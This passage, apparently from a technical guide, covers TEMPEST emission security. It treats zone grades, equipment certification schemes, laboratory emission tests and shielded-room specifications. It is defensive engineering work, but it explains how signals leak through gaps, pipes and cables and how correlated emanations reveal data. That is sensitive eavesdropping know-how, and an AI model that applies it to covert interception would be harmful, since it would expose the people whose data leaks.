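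The formula is a poor substitute for measurement. It puts the cut-off at a wavelength twice the width of the gap, but Gabrielson's text puts it at about ten times the width. For steel reinforcement spaced 15 cm apart, a signal at 148.5 MHz would lose about 17 dB according to the formula and less than 3 dB according to the text, and that difference alone could move a room into another zone.

BSI is more cautious about ordinary walls, stating that only metal shields effectively and that masonry, glass, concrete and wood are not significant obstacles. The concrete wall in Bari and colleagues' test was a significant obstacle, so BSI's claim does not hold for every wall, but it is a sensible assumption until someone has surveyed the building.

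A room can lose a good grade when a new neighbor moves in, even without any building work. If a tenant rents the floor above the core room, the boundary moves from the fence to the ceiling, 3 m away. The German authorities would then have to examine the case individually, because the boundary is closer than 8 m. They would have to do so even though the room would seem to fall in Zone 1, with a total of 3.5 dB: −16.5 dB from the distance rule plus the US Air Force's allowance of 20 dB for a concrete floor on a steel pan.

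The tenant also gains access to shared pipes, ducts and cables. BSI requires the organization to have sole control over this infrastructure throughout the controlled area. Without it, the organization must either use Level A equipment at specified minimum distances or put zone-approved devices in a shielded enclosure with filters on every outgoing line. Many companies that rent part of an office building face this choice, even if their walls shield well.

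The heating pipe is the easiest change to overlook, because repeating the radio survey might give the same result as before. ANSSI estimates that eavesdroppers can pick up radiated signals from a few tens of meters away and conducted signals from several hundred. A pipe from the core room to the street could therefore carry a signal beyond the 40 m of building and land on which the room's grade is based. The French remedy is to interrupt the metal with an insulating sleeve inside the security zone. In 1991 SCSSI described a sleeve about 20 cm long, usually made of Teflon.

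A zone grade therefore needs regular review. SCSSI recommended checking the installation once a year and after every change to the building or equipment. ANSSI requires an audit when the site first seeks approval and another after each significant change. The Spanish Ministry of Defence asks on one of its security forms for the room's TEMPEST zone and the date the measurement expires.

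## Choosing and certifying equipment

A room's zone determines how weak the emissions from equipment in it must be. The engineer then needs evidence that a particular product meets that limit, usually a certificate issued or recognized by a national authority.

When NSA described its list of certified products in 2012, it said certification meant that the company had shown its product met the national test standard and that it had manufacturing controls to keep later copies compliant. The certificate applied only to the listed manufacturer, product and configuration. NSA did not guarantee that the product was fit for use, and it warned that equipment connected to a certified product might not meet the standard.

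To earn the certificate, a company submitted an assessment of its manufacturing process, a proposal for the product and a test plan. Once NSA had approved all three, the company tested a unit from the production line as planned. It then submitted the test report, a list of the features that kept emissions low, and a record of the exact configuration. NSA specialists took part in the evaluation and in later inspections. Under an earlier scheme, the government had relied almost entirely on private specialists to decide whether a product complied.

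### SDIP-27 and its counterparts

NATO's equipment standard is SDIP-27. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *TEMPEST standards and guides* gives its full title as "TEMPEST Requirements and Evaluation Procedures". SDIP-27 replaced three older documents, one for each level. Interelectronix, a display manufacturer, lists AMSG 788A as the predecessor of Level B and AMSG 784 as that of Level C, which leaves AMSG 720B for Level A. The old names can still appear in contracts. An active form for reports on test instruments, held by the online US specifications library EverySpec, cites AMSG 720B beside the American standard.

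SDIP-27 has gone through several editions. Eurotempest (2026), a testing company, advertises a network switch certified to Level B under SDIP-27/2, while the French firewall maker Stormshield reports a Level B classification from ANSSI under SDIP-27/3. Outsiders cannot see what changed between these editions, so a buyer should check which one a certificate refers to.

The American counterpart is NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), usually cited as NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* still refers to it, and ranks Level I as the highest containment of classified signals and Level III as the lowest.

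The European Union has its own standard, IASG 7-03. While IASG 7-03 was still in draft, the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2012) allowed SDIP-27/1's test methods and limits instead.

| | NATO SDIP-27 | US TEMPEST/1-92 | EU IASG 7-03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, strictest first | A, B, C | I, II, III | A, B, C |
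| Earlier basis | AMSG 720B, 788A and 784 | TEMPEST/1-91 | SDIP-27/1, as a stopgap |
| Access to the text | NATO CONFIDENTIAL | About half released, without limits | EU CONFIDENTIAL |

Vendors usually treat the levels in each column as equivalent, and Eurotempest's switch is certified to Level B under both the NATO and EU standards. It is less certain that the US levels match the others. According to NSA, Level I equipment provides acceptable security against both radiated and conducted signals, but Levels II and III cover only radiated signals and assume a protected location. NATO's Level B seems to include conducted signals, because ANSSI uses a separate name, "zone 1 equipment", for products tested only for radiated signals. A US Level II certificate may therefore omit the conducted signals that a NATO Level B certificate covers.

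### Planning the test

NSA (1999) released the American standard with about half of its 172 pages blacked out. Readers can follow a test from start to finish using the remaining text, but they can't repeat one.

The tester begins by tracing the classified data through the equipment. The outline plan that Cryptome published lists example sources, including the data sent to a printer and the link between processor and memory. If the data change format, code or timing, the tester has to treat the result as a different signal. The plan also lists circuits that might pick up the data by accident, such as a clock that serves several parts of the machine.

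Next, the tester writes messages that take the equipment through all its normal conditions and are easy to recognize if they leak. In the plan, the tester also predicts how each leak would look on the receiver. If the tester leaves out an operating mode without a good reason, the approval will not cover that mode.

The equipment under test normally stands on a copper or brass plate in a shielded chamber, while the computer that feeds it test messages stays outside. That computer handles the same data, so testers could easily mistake its emissions for a leak from the equipment. Before the formal test, they switch off only the equipment under test and check that the remaining signals are below the limits, apart from some low-frequency noise on the power line.

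The team also has to prove that its receiver is sensitive enough. In one method, the team feeds in a steady tone and raises its level until the output is 3 dB above the receiver's noise alone. The tone and the noise then have equal power, and the tone is the weakest signal that the receiver can detect without further processing.

### Searching for the data

While the test messages run, the tester looks for emissions that change with the data. An interference laboratory does not check for this. NSA's sample displays show the known RED signal on one oscilloscope trace and the received signal on another.

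A simplified calculation shows how much it helps to know the data. Suppose that the equipment sends N random bits, and that the tester writes each bit d as +1 or −1. If the data leak with strength a, the received voltage y for each bit is

y = a × d + noise.

The tester multiplies each voltage by the known bit and averages the results:

average of (d × y) = a + remaining noise.

Because d × d is always 1, averaging leaves the leak unchanged. The noise has no relation to the data, so averaging over N bits shrinks it by a factor of √N. With 10,000 bits, the noise falls by a factor of 100, or 40 dB, so a leak that began 30 dB below the noise ends up 10 dB above it. NSA's actual methods of analysis are in a separate classified handbook.

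An eavesdropper cannot do the same calculation because he does not know the bits in advance. The American standard therefore treats emissions as compromising only if they would reveal the data, not if they merely correlate with it.

For radiated signals, the tester measures the electric field with an antenna 1 m from the equipment, and the magnetic field with a loop whose center is also 1 m away. He first moves the antenna to find the strongest emission, repeating this at least once for every tenfold increase in frequency. If no position stands out, he points the antenna at likely weak spots, such as doors, air vents and cable entrances. He varies the receiver's bandwidth until the signal is clearest. An example schedule in Cryptome's copy covers electric fields from 1 MHz to 10 GHz. The upper limit is ten times the highest frequency in the French building survey.

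To measure conducted signals, the tester connects the receiver to the power line and to the BLACK signal and control lines. The standard also has a procedure for emissions on RED lines. The cables must be the type the customer will use. Where the installation does not require metal conduit, equipment for Levels II and III has a standard layout instead, with an unshielded 2 m extension on the power cord and at least 2 m of signal cable. These cables all run 5 cm above the metal plate. This layout prevents the tester from getting a good result by keeping the cables unusually short.

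### Comparing the results with the limits

The next table shows how a tester might sort four emissions from a desktop computer. Everything in it is invented, including the limit of 30 dBµV/m at 1 m.

| Frequency | Level | What happens when the data change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 MHz | 38 dBµV/m | Nothing | Equipment noise, no leak found |
| 148.5 MHz | 34 dBµV/m | The trace follows the picture on the screen | Compromising and above the limit, so the computer fails |
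| 297 MHz | 22 dBµV/m | The trace follows the picture on the screen | Below the limit, but the tester records it |
| 400 MHz | 33 dBµV/m | The strength varies with the number of ones in each byte | An analyst has to judge what it reveals |

The strongest emission, at 45 MHz, is the least useful to an eavesdropper, though it would concern an interference laboratory most. It could still hide a weaker leak at the same frequency. The government reserves the right to check whether the tester has identified such emissions correctly.

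The 400 MHz emission is harder to judge. Of the 256 possible bytes, 70 contain exactly four ones, so a signal that reveals only the number of ones may leave many candidates. If the message is ordinary text, though, those counts could be enough to reconstruct some words. NSA's guidance on this kind of leak is blacked out.

The standard also allows testers to search for peak emissions from any cause. If the strongest peaks are below the limit, testers can skip the correlation step because they don't have to find out what produces the peaks. This is quicker, but a product with a noisy power supply might fail the peak search and then pass a search for correlated emissions.

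Narrowly passing a test is weak evidence that equipment meets the limit, because NSA accepts a measurement error of up to 2 dB in either direction below 1 GHz and 4 dB above. With a hypothetical limit of 30 dBµV/m, equipment with a true level of 31 could measure 29 and pass. A careful manufacturer would aim for a result several decibels below the limit.

The final report contains the measurements, photographs of the setup, circuit diagrams of the parts that suppress emissions, and any departures from the plan. The most useful part for an installer is the list of critical installation details. If the equipment passed only with a certain shielded cable or ground connection, the installer has to use the same one. The authority may permit a shorter plan and report for Level III.

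### What remains blacked out

NSA removed all 30 pages of limits for the three levels. It also removed the categories that match each kind of data signal to a test, most of the required frequency ranges and bandwidths, the methods for measuring emissions, and the highest data rates the standard covers. The reasoning behind the limits is in another classified document, NACSEM 5009.

The usual NATO distances give only a rough estimate of how much the limits differ between levels. If the limits simply followed distances of 1, 20 and 100 m, Level B would permit emissions 26 dB stronger than Level A, and Level C another 14 dB. If Level A were instead based on an eavesdropper 8 m away, as the German zones might suggest, the difference between Levels A and B would be only 8 dB. Neither estimate gives an absolute limit for any level.

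NSA states that compliant equipment may still radiate compromising emanations beyond 1 m, and that the standard does not cover judging the installation as a whole.

### How manufacturers reduce emissions

The most visible measure is a metal case, and its weak points are the openings. Applied to a case, Gabrielson's rough formula for gaps in a building's metal structure shows that a 10 cm slot would weaken a 150 MHz signal by about 20 dB, while a 1 cm hole would weaken it by 40 dB. Many small ventilation holes are therefore better than one long slot. Even a very thin seam counts as a long slot, so designers close it with conducting gaskets and closely spaced screws. A well-sealed case also traps heat, as Bell's enclosed mixer did.

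Every cable that leaves the case can carry a signal past the shield. A filtered connector diverts high frequencies to the case and lets lower ones through. This works well for a slow device such as a USB keyboard, which typically sends 1.5 million bits a second and does not need frequencies above a few tens of megahertz. It does not work for a video cable such as HDMI, which sends nearly 1.5 billion bits a second over each pair of data wires for a common 1,920 × 1,080 screen. A filter that blocked a leak at 148.5 MHz would also block part of the picture signal.

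The designer can use optical fiber for fast links. Fiber carries light rather than electric current, so it doesn't radiate a radio signal or conduct one out of the case, provided the cable has no metal armor or wires. The converters at both ends are electronic and still need to be inside a shield.

Slower switching reduces the problem at its source. A pulse with a rise time t contains much less energy above the frequency

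f = 1 ÷ (π × t).

That frequency is about 318 MHz for a rise time of 1 nanosecond and 32 MHz for 10 nanoseconds. At 318 MHz and above, the slower pulse is about 20 dB weaker. This is probably why NSA's testers work out one signaling rate from the data and another from how quickly the circuit switches. But a fast video link allows less than a nanosecond for each bit, so the designer cannot lengthen the rise time to 10 nanoseconds and has to rely on shielding, fiber or a lower voltage, which the Naval Research Laboratory used in 1956.

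### Why the certificate covers a whole set

A computer, monitor and keyboard may each emit little on their own but a lot when connected, because the cables between them can act as antennas. If two devices each emit exactly at the limit on the same frequency, their combined field can exceed it by 6 dB. NSA's standard therefore does not apply to single components, and it describes testing a separate power supply as "meaningless".

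In Germany, BSI approves an equipment set, such as a workstation with its monitor, mouse and keyboard. The user may not change, exchange or add any component. BSI regards a changed set as a new, untested one that generally has no approval. An office that replaces a broken mouse with a similar one from a shop could therefore lose its approval. The rule makes sense even for small parts because a user cannot tell by looking at a new cable how much it will radiate. The keyboard cable that Bari and colleagues soldered still worked normally, even though the repair had turned it into an antenna.

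Units of the same model can also differ, as Boak found when five machines of one model radiated differently. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019) addresses this with a production short test. After a full test of the prototype, the manufacturer gives every production unit a reduced test that concentrates on the prototype's weakest points. This is usually a repeat of the radiated test on which the prototype performed worst. If a unit's result is unacceptable, the manufacturer must partly or fully retest selected units.

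The short test is a sensible way to save time, but it could miss other kinds of fault. For example, if a worker fits the wrong filter to a power connector, the unit might pass a radiated test and still leak signals along the power line. The company's quality control has to catch such errors.

The same guidelines require a completely new evaluation after any modification. For a repair, the manufacturer should inform the national authority, in advance if possible, document the work and confirm that the product still complies. The public text does not explain exactly where a repair becomes a modification. Replacing a part with an identical one is presumably a repair, but installing a newer version of the same power supply might count as a modification. A buyer should settle this with the authority before the first breakdown, especially for equipment with a long service life.

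### The national schemes in 2026

Authorities differ mainly in whether they approve a product or the company that makes it. NSA and BSI approve products. The EU accredits companies because keeping a list of approved models became a burden as computers began to change more quickly.

| Scheme | What the authority assesses | Check on production units | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A complete equipment set | An emission test of individual devices | No part may change |
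| US certified products (2012 rules) | The product and the manufacturing process | Full test of one unit, then inspections | Listed configuration only |
| US zoned products (2012 rules) | One commercial product from the line | None described | No NSA certification |
| EU | The company and its test records | Short test of every unit | Some countries may reject self-certified products |

The German scheme gives the strongest evidence about the particular machine a user receives, because individual devices need an emission test even for Zone 3. BSI also has a short measurement procedure (KMV in German), which its glossary lists but does not describe. The procedure may be a quick check, like the EU's production short test, that makes it affordable to test individual devices.

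In the United States, NSA's *TEMPEST Certification Program* covered certified products, test services and zoned equipment in 2013. NSA still lists a program of that name on its *Cybersecurity Products & Services* page, but the details may have changed. Zoned equipment offered cheaper assurance. According to NSA's *Zoned Equipment*, it consisted of ordinary commercial products that laboratories had tested against part of the national standard and rated for Zone B or C. The rating came from testing a single unit, and copies of one model can differ so much that it is weaker evidence than a German test of the actual device.

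The EU scheme is the best documented. Each country's authority inspects its companies at least every three years and reviews the test records of their prototypes. Before accrediting a manufacturer with fewer than 10 prototypes, the authority should endorse the records of at least 70% of them. The recommended share is 50% for 10 to 20 prototypes and 30% for more than 20, up to a maximum of 10 prototypes. The authority must eventually endorse every product the company delivers.

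A company can also gain the right to certify its own equipment. The Council recommends that a newcomer certify only production units, using the short test. With experience, the company may certify prototypes for Levels B and C. Authorities should be reluctant to extend this right to Level A, because that equipment will be used where the threat is highest. The national authority must endorse a self-certified prototype, and for Level A it must do so before the company offers the product to a customer. The certificate must state that it rests on self-certification, since a member state may accept only certificates endorsed by its own authority.

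This arrangement gets new products to customers sooner, but it gives the manufacturer an interest in the result. The safeguards are the inspections, the endorsed records and a dispute procedure that lets the customer's authority make its own measurements. The rules may have changed in December 2025, when the Council of the European Union issued another document with the same title.

The United Kingdom has run the CESG Formal TEMPEST Certification Scheme, and Canada has run the Canadian Industrial TEMPEST Program. Their NATO membership does not guarantee that either country will accept another member's certificate for national use, so buyers there should ask the national authority which certificates it currently recognizes.

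Few companies make this equipment. BlueSpace Technology's *The only Romanian company certified TEMPEST at European Union level* (2020) reported that the EU list then contained only five accredited manufacturers. Prices are also hard to establish in advance. GAO's 1986 figures are too old to budget from, so a buyer needs current quotations.

Product lists are a useful starting point but incomplete. NATO's *Application Form* page for its product catalogue warns of a backlog of approved products not yet listed. NSA said a product might be missing from its list because the company had never applied, was still in the process, had failed, or had lost its certification. Before ordering, the buyer should obtain the certificate itself and compare its model numbers, cables and options with those in the quotation.

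## Specifying and testing a shielded room

An organization that cannot get equipment with low enough emissions can put ordinary equipment inside a metal shield. The best-known American specification for such shields is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (94-106, 1994), which the agency released after a freedom-of-information appeal. Its requirement of 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz applies only to the filters on the incoming power lines. A separate graph sets the attenuation of the room.

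The power-line figure is an insertion loss, the drop in a signal when a filter goes into its path. A loss of 100 dB leaves 1/100,000 of the voltage, or one ten-billionth of the power. For a room, 100 dB of shielding leaves 1/100,000 of the field strength.

A contract for the room needs a figure for each kind of field. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a model contract text from the US Navy's construction command, suggests these minimums:

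| Field | Minimum attenuation |
|---|---|
| Magnetic | 60 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kHz |
| Electric | 100 dB from 1 kHz to 50 MHz |
| Plane wave (a radio wave far from its source) | 100 dB from 50 MHz to 10 GHz |

The text covers rooms under 50 m², so shielding a whole compute hall would need a specification of its own.

### Why magnetic fields are hardest to stop

A metal sheet reflects part of the field that reaches it and absorbs part of what enters. Absorption depends on the skin depth, the distance in which the field inside the metal falls to 37% of its strength:

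skin depth = √(resistivity ÷ (π × frequency × permeability))

absorption in dB = 8.7 × thickness ÷ skin depth.

Permeability measures how strongly a material concentrates a magnetic field. Steel has a high permeability, so its skin depth is small. The next table is for steel with a tenth of copper's conductivity and 200 times the permeability of air, though real steels vary widely.

| Sheet | Absorption at 1 kHz | At 14 kHz | At 1 MHz |
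|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1.9 mm | 35 dB | 132 dB | Over 1,000 dB |
| Aluminum foil, 0.05 mm | 0.2 dB | 0.6 dB | 5 dB |

Foil therefore has to rely on reflection. A sheet reflects a field well if the field's ratio of electric to magnetic strength is very different from the ratio inside the metal. That ratio is high for a radio wave and very low in metal, so reflection from the steel sheet would weaken a 1 kHz wave by about 105 dB. Close to a coil, the field is mostly magnetic and its ratio is nearly as low as the metal's. With the coil 0.3 m away, reflection at 1 kHz contributes only about 1 dB, and absorption in the steel has to provide the rest of the attenuation.

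The calculated total for the steel at 14 kHz is about 145 dB, far more than the 60 dB NAVFAC asks for. But some bolted panels use steel only 0.55 mm thick, and a single sheet of it should provide about 53 dB at 15 kHz. Gabrielson lists 48 dB for a single-walled room at that frequency but does not specify the metal, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

### Gaps between panels

Gabrielson's formula for openings in a building's metal structure also applies to a slot between two panels. Written in terms of wavelength, it is

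attenuation in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (λ ÷ 2L),

where λ is the wavelength and L is the slot's longest dimension.

*RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a model contract text from the US Army Corps of Engineers, specifies screws 75 or 100 mm apart for a bolted room. If two panels touched only at screws 75 mm apart, each gap between them would act as a slot of that length. At 100 MHz, the wavelength is 3 m and the attenuation is 20 × log₁₀ (3 ÷ 0.15), or 26 dB. The attenuation falls to 6 dB at 1 GHz and zero at 2 GHz, and thicker steel would not improve these figures.

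For 100 dB of shielding at 1 GHz, the slot could be no longer than 1.5 micrometers. Panels therefore need continuous contact along their edges, and USACE specifies metal channels that overlap them by at least 16 mm and press evenly on the joint. The overlap also makes any remaining gap deeper, which improves the shielding, an effect the thin-sheet formula leaves out. In a welded room, the seam is continuous metal.

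### Air vents

A room also needs air, and a deep, narrow metal tube can let air through while blocking radio waves. Below its cut-off frequency, a wave cannot travel along the tube and fades rapidly. For a rectangular tube,

cut-off frequency = speed of light ÷ (2 × width)

attenuation in dB = 27.3 × (length ÷ width) × √(1 − (frequency ÷ cut-off frequency)²).

Well below the cut-off frequency, the square root is close to 1, so the tube attenuates signals by about 27 dB over a length equal to its width. A tube three times as long as it is wide gives about 82 dB.

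A honeycomb vent consists of many such tubes side by side. To size one for 100 dB at 10 GHz, the designer can start from USACE's rule that the cut-off must be at least 1.5 times the highest frequency. A cut-off of 15 GHz requires cells 10 mm wide. At 10 GHz, the square root is 0.745, so the cells provide about 20 dB for each cell width of depth and must be five widths, or 50 mm, deep. USACE specifies the same 5 to 1 ratio for 100 dB.

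Smaller cells allow a thinner vent. With cells 6 mm wide, the cut-off is 25 GHz and each 6 mm of depth adds 25 dB of attenuation, so a depth of 24 mm provides 100 dB, which is just enough. Making the vent 30 mm deep raises the calculated attenuation to 125 dB, which leaves a margin for imperfect joints. However, smaller cells put more metal in the path of the air.

The model text lets the designer choose 1 GHz or 10 GHz as the top frequency, but its 100 mm limit for a vent cell suits only 1 GHz, because a cell that wide has a cut-off of 1.5 GHz. If the designer selects 10 GHz and forgets to change the cell size, the contractor could follow the contract and install a vent that barely weakens a 10 GHz signal.

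Cooling limits how much equipment the room can hold, as Bell's enclosed mixer showed. NAVFAC's minimum is one air inlet and one outlet, each 300 mm square. At an air speed of 3 m/s, this allows an airflow of up to 0.27 m³/s. If the air warms by 10 °C, it removes about 3.3 kW of heat, enough for several workstations but not for a rack of AI servers.

### Pipes and optical fibers

The same principle applies to pipes. USACE limits the bore to 100 mm, again for signals up to 1 GHz, and requires an unbroken metal section five diameters long. It also requires this section to be welded or brazed to the shield around its full circumference. A round tube has a slightly higher cut-off than a square one of the same width and provides about 32 dB of attenuation per diameter of length.

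Water makes a pipe less effective at blocking radio signals. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air, and the pipe's cut-off frequency falls by the same factor. A 100 mm round pipe has a cut-off of about 1.8 GHz when empty but only 200 MHz when full. Water absorbs signals strongly at 10 GHz but much less below 1 GHz. A designer can raise the cut-off by dividing the flow among narrower pipes, and testers should measure the room with the pipes full.

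No wire may pass through any of these tubes. A tube with a wire inside becomes a coaxial cable, which has no cut-off and carries signals of any frequency. USACE forbids louver rods in the vents and metal strengthening wires in fiber cables. A metal-free fiber cable can pass through a round tube 5 mm wide and 25 mm long, which provides well over 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz even when filled with the cable's plastic. USACE therefore recommends converting voice and data lines to fiber before they cross the shield.

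The outside of a metal conduit or pipe can still carry a signal away. For a TEMPEST room, NAVFAC requires a nonmetallic section at least 150 mm long in every metal electrical conduit, starting within 50 mm of the shield. This minimum is slightly shorter than the French sleeve of about 20 cm.

Testing against NSA's grounding rule can reveal such connections. The room has one connection to the building's structure, with a resistance of no more than 1 ohm. When the installer removes it, the resistance between the room and the structure must be at least 10 million ohms. A lower reading means that some other metal, perhaps a pipe or a misplaced screw, is touching the room.

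### Doors

A door has to make electrical contact around its whole edge each time it closes. In a common design, a brass knife edge on either the door or the frame slides between two rows of springy metal fingers on the other. Dirt, corrosion or a bent finger can open a gap, and paint on the contact surface can insulate the entire joint.

Because doors lose attenuation as they wear, USACE asks for a door that starts 10 or 20 dB better than the room. The door must then keep meeting the room's requirement through 100,000 openings and 15 years, or about 27 openings per working day. At 100 a day, it would reach 100,000 openings in four years.

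NAVFAC requires hinges and latches to last only 10,000 openings without losing attenuation, which a door used 100 times a day would reach in about five months. In a note, NAVFAC tells designers to consult the Navy's specialists before accepting a door that its maker has tested for fewer than 10,000 openings, but the test in the contract text stops at 5,000. The buyer should correct this inconsistency and base the required number of openings on expected traffic.

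USACE also specifies a counter inside the room, spare contact fingers, and ramps that protect the threshold from equipment carts. At a busy entrance, a small lobby with a shielded door at each end can keep the enclosure closed while people pass through. An electrical lock stops both doors from opening together in normal use. Some doors use compressed air to press flat metal surfaces together. This avoids the delicate fingers, but the doors need a compressor and a way to open if the compressor fails.

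### Power filters

A power filter must let through current at 50 or 60 Hz and block higher-frequency signals. NSA's lower limit of 1 kHz makes this difficult because it is only about 17 times the American mains frequency of 60 Hz. In a simple filter, each coil or capacitor adds about 20 dB of loss for every tenfold rise in frequency. Even if the filter started working just above 60 Hz, it would need five of these parts to reach 100 dB at 1 kHz. If the requirement began at 14 kHz, as in NAVFAC's text for telephone and signal lines, three would be enough.

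A filter labeled "100 dB" can be weaker at low frequencies. USACE warns that the usual military test measures a filter under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz. Another class of filter must also perform under full load below 100 kHz, and it usually weighs two to three times as much. The buyer should ask for measurements at the lowest frequency in the contract, with full current flowing. USACE wants results at 20%, 50% and 100% of the rated current.

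Every power conductor needs a filter, including the neutral. To test a filter for TEMPEST, the laboratory sends a signal from the equipment side toward the supply, the direction a leak would travel. NSA limits the voltage lost across a filter to 2% and requires the filter to run at full load for ten hours before testing. The filter's case may become no more than 25 °C warmer than the room.

Computers draw current in pulses rather than a smooth wave, which puts extra strain on filters. USACE advises using a filter at no more than half its rating for such loads, so a 100-ampere filter should supply at most 50 amperes. An alternative is a shielded transformer between the filter and the computers.

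### Acceptance tests

Testers look for leaks while workers can still reach the seams. A weld that looks excellent may still fail, according to NAVFAC. The testers connect an oscillator at about 100 kHz to opposite corners of the shield, so that current flows through the metal skin. They then move a handheld receiver, or "sniffer", along every seam. Current detours around a crack, and the receiver picks up the resulting magnetic field. If the reading changes abruptly by more than 10 dB, the welder repairs the spot and the testers check it again.

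Floor tests need preparation because nobody can reach the underside after installation. USACE places permanent test wires beneath the metal before installation and requires the floor to pass before workers pour concrete over it. The US Air Force opposes covering the floor with concrete because the slab makes later tests and repairs difficult.

The sniffer finds leaks but does not measure the room's attenuation. For that, the team compares the signal between two antennas with and without the wall:

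attenuation in dB = level without the wall − level through the wall.

The receiver must be able to detect the signal that gets through the wall. If the signal without the wall is 90 dB above the receiver's noise, the team cannot distinguish a room with 95 dB of attenuation from one with 105 dB, because both reduce the signal below the noise. The team needs a stronger transmitter or a more sensitive receiver.

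The choice of test frequencies also affects the result. IEEE 299 is the usual civilian test method. This table compares NSA's list with the frequencies in NAVFAC's description of IEEE 299 and in USACE's model text.

| Field | NSA 94-106 | IEEE 299, according to NAVFAC | USACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1, 10 and 100 kHz; 1 MHz | 150 kHz | 14 and 400 kHz; 10.1 MHz |
| Electric | 1, 10 and 100 kHz; 1 and 10 MHz | 200 kHz; 1 and 18 MHz | 200 kHz; 16 MHz |
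| Plane wave | 100 and 400 MHz; 1 and 10 GHz | 400 MHz | 100 and 415 MHz; 1.29 or 18 GHz |

NAVFAC's list of test frequencies for IEEE 299 is short and probably comes from an older military test. A contract should therefore name the frequencies as well as the standard. A vent with 100 mm cells, for example, would pass a test at 400 MHz but leak at 10 GHz.

For magnetic and electric fields, NSA places the antennas on opposite sides of the wall, separated by 61 cm plus the wall's thickness. For plane waves, the transmitter stands at least 6 m from the wall where practical. NSA prefers the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, as they would be in a real attack, while NAVFAC says IEEE 299 reverses them. In a small room, the transmitter can't be both inside and 6 m from the wall, so the test plan has to settle which takes priority.

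NSA requires at least one test location for every 180 square feet (17 m²) of surface. A room measuring 6 × 4 × 3 m has 108 m² of walls, floor and ceiling, so it needs at least seven locations. Testing each one at all 13 combinations of field and frequency gives 91 readings. The team must also test around the door frame, ducts, filters and every accessible joint. The lowest reading becomes the attenuation of the whole room. This rule is stricter than the one in the French survey of ordinary buildings, which disregards the worst 10% of frequencies.

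A room can pass its shielding test and then fail after other trades finish their work. Someone may put a screw through the shield, run a cable through a vent, or scrape the door contacts. NAVFAC recommends repeating a limited test once the wall coverings and floor are in place. The team sweeps the room at one plane-wave frequency, probes any new leak with a magnetic field, and retests after repairs.

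NSA expects the room to keep its attenuation for five years without major maintenance if the owner follows the manufacturer's routine. It sets no interval for retesting the door. A sensible plan would schedule door tests by the counter reading and also test the door after the contact fingers are damaged or replaced. The test wires that USACE leaves in place make it easier to check the seams at the same time.

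### When a SCIF needs radio shielding

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is an accredited US space for handling the most tightly held intelligence. Many SCIFs do not need a shielded room. The governing directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires uniform standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2021) sets out the detailed rules in version 1.5.1 of its *Technical Specifications* for building and running SCIFs.

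Under those rules, the CTTA orders radio protection for the walls if the SCIF processes information electronically and its signals would be too strong at the edge of the inspectable space. A reading room that holds only paper does not meet the first condition, and a computer room in the middle of a large guarded base may not meet the second. A SCIF in a rented office building is much more likely to meet both. The public text gives no attenuation figure for this decision.

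When a wall needs protection, one standard design puts a layer of foil between plywood and gypsum board. Power and signal wiring must run on the wall's surface or in front of it so that installers don't cut into the foil. The CTTA can also call for treated windows, special doors, and metal pipes that are grounded or fitted with insulating breaks.

Foil in the walls may achieve little if the door is ordinary. The specifications allow solid wooden doors, which are nearly transparent to radio waves. A door opening 2.1 m high is longer than half a wavelength at 148.5 MHz, the pixel rate of a common screen, so the slot formula gives no attenuation. The specifications also require doors to meet the CTTA's TEMPEST guidance, which a designer should ask for before ordering a door.

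In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* distinguishes ICD 705, which often takes advantage of the distance between the SCIF and the edge of the site, from NSA 94-106, which requires shielding on all six sides of the room. The directive requires a waiver, with a documented need, to exceed the uniform standards, so an organization cannot choose the stronger version just to be safe. Shielding ordered by the CTTA presumably needs no waiver, since the standards already provide for it.

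Lawyers and property advisers have disagreed about whether these rules became stricter in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) told landlords that a new ICD 705 required radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. But Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) says that version 1.5.1, which makes shielding conditional, still applies.

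A change in deadlines may explain the confusion. The 2010 directive let existing SCIFs keep their older standards until their next accreditation. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a January 2025 memorandum required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. An old facility could therefore have faced major work even without a new shielding rule. On May 4, 2026, the government withdrew the requirement for formal compliance plans, and Cushman & Wakefield now expects individual programs to set the pace of compliance. A revised standard is due, so anyone designing a SCIF should ask the accrediting official which version will apply.

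### Full rooms, foil and shielded racks

Gabrielson's figures show roughly what different kinds of construction can achieve. The magnetic figures are for 15 kHz, except the foil room's, which is for 10 kHz.

| Construction | Low-frequency magnetic field | Field at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Two metal walls, electrically separate | 84 dB | 120 dB |
| Two metal walls, connected | 68 dB | 100 dB |
| One metal wall | 48 dB | 90 dB |
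| Conductive foil | 28 dB | 72 dB |

The foil room does better at some other frequencies, with 105 dB at 100 MHz and 90 dB at 400 MHz, but falls to 66 dB at 10 GHz. These values would meet Kuhn's 60 dB for an eavesdropper 30 m away, but most fall short of the 100 dB needed against one at the wall. The figures are for a complete foil room, so foil on the walls alone would give much less.

For a full room, USACE recommends welding if the owner needs 100 dB of shielding over a long life. It associates bolted rooms with about 50 dB of lasting protection and suggests them for use of ten years or less, or where the owner may want to move the room. In Compliance Magazine says that modular rooms can provide 100 dB up to 10 GHz. Both figures may be right, since a new bolted room can perform well and then deteriorate as its joints loosen or corrode.

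A shielded rack puts the metal around the servers instead of around the room. It needs less metal and can suit a building whose walls are hard to alter, but it still needs a contact seal, honeycomb vents, power filters and fiber entries. Opening the rack for a repair while the equipment is running removes the protection. Screens and keyboards outside the rack remain unshielded. Twenty racks have at least twenty doors to maintain and test, so a single shielded room may be simpler for a large number of racks. A buyer should ask for attenuation measurements of the complete rack with its cables, filters and cooling in place.

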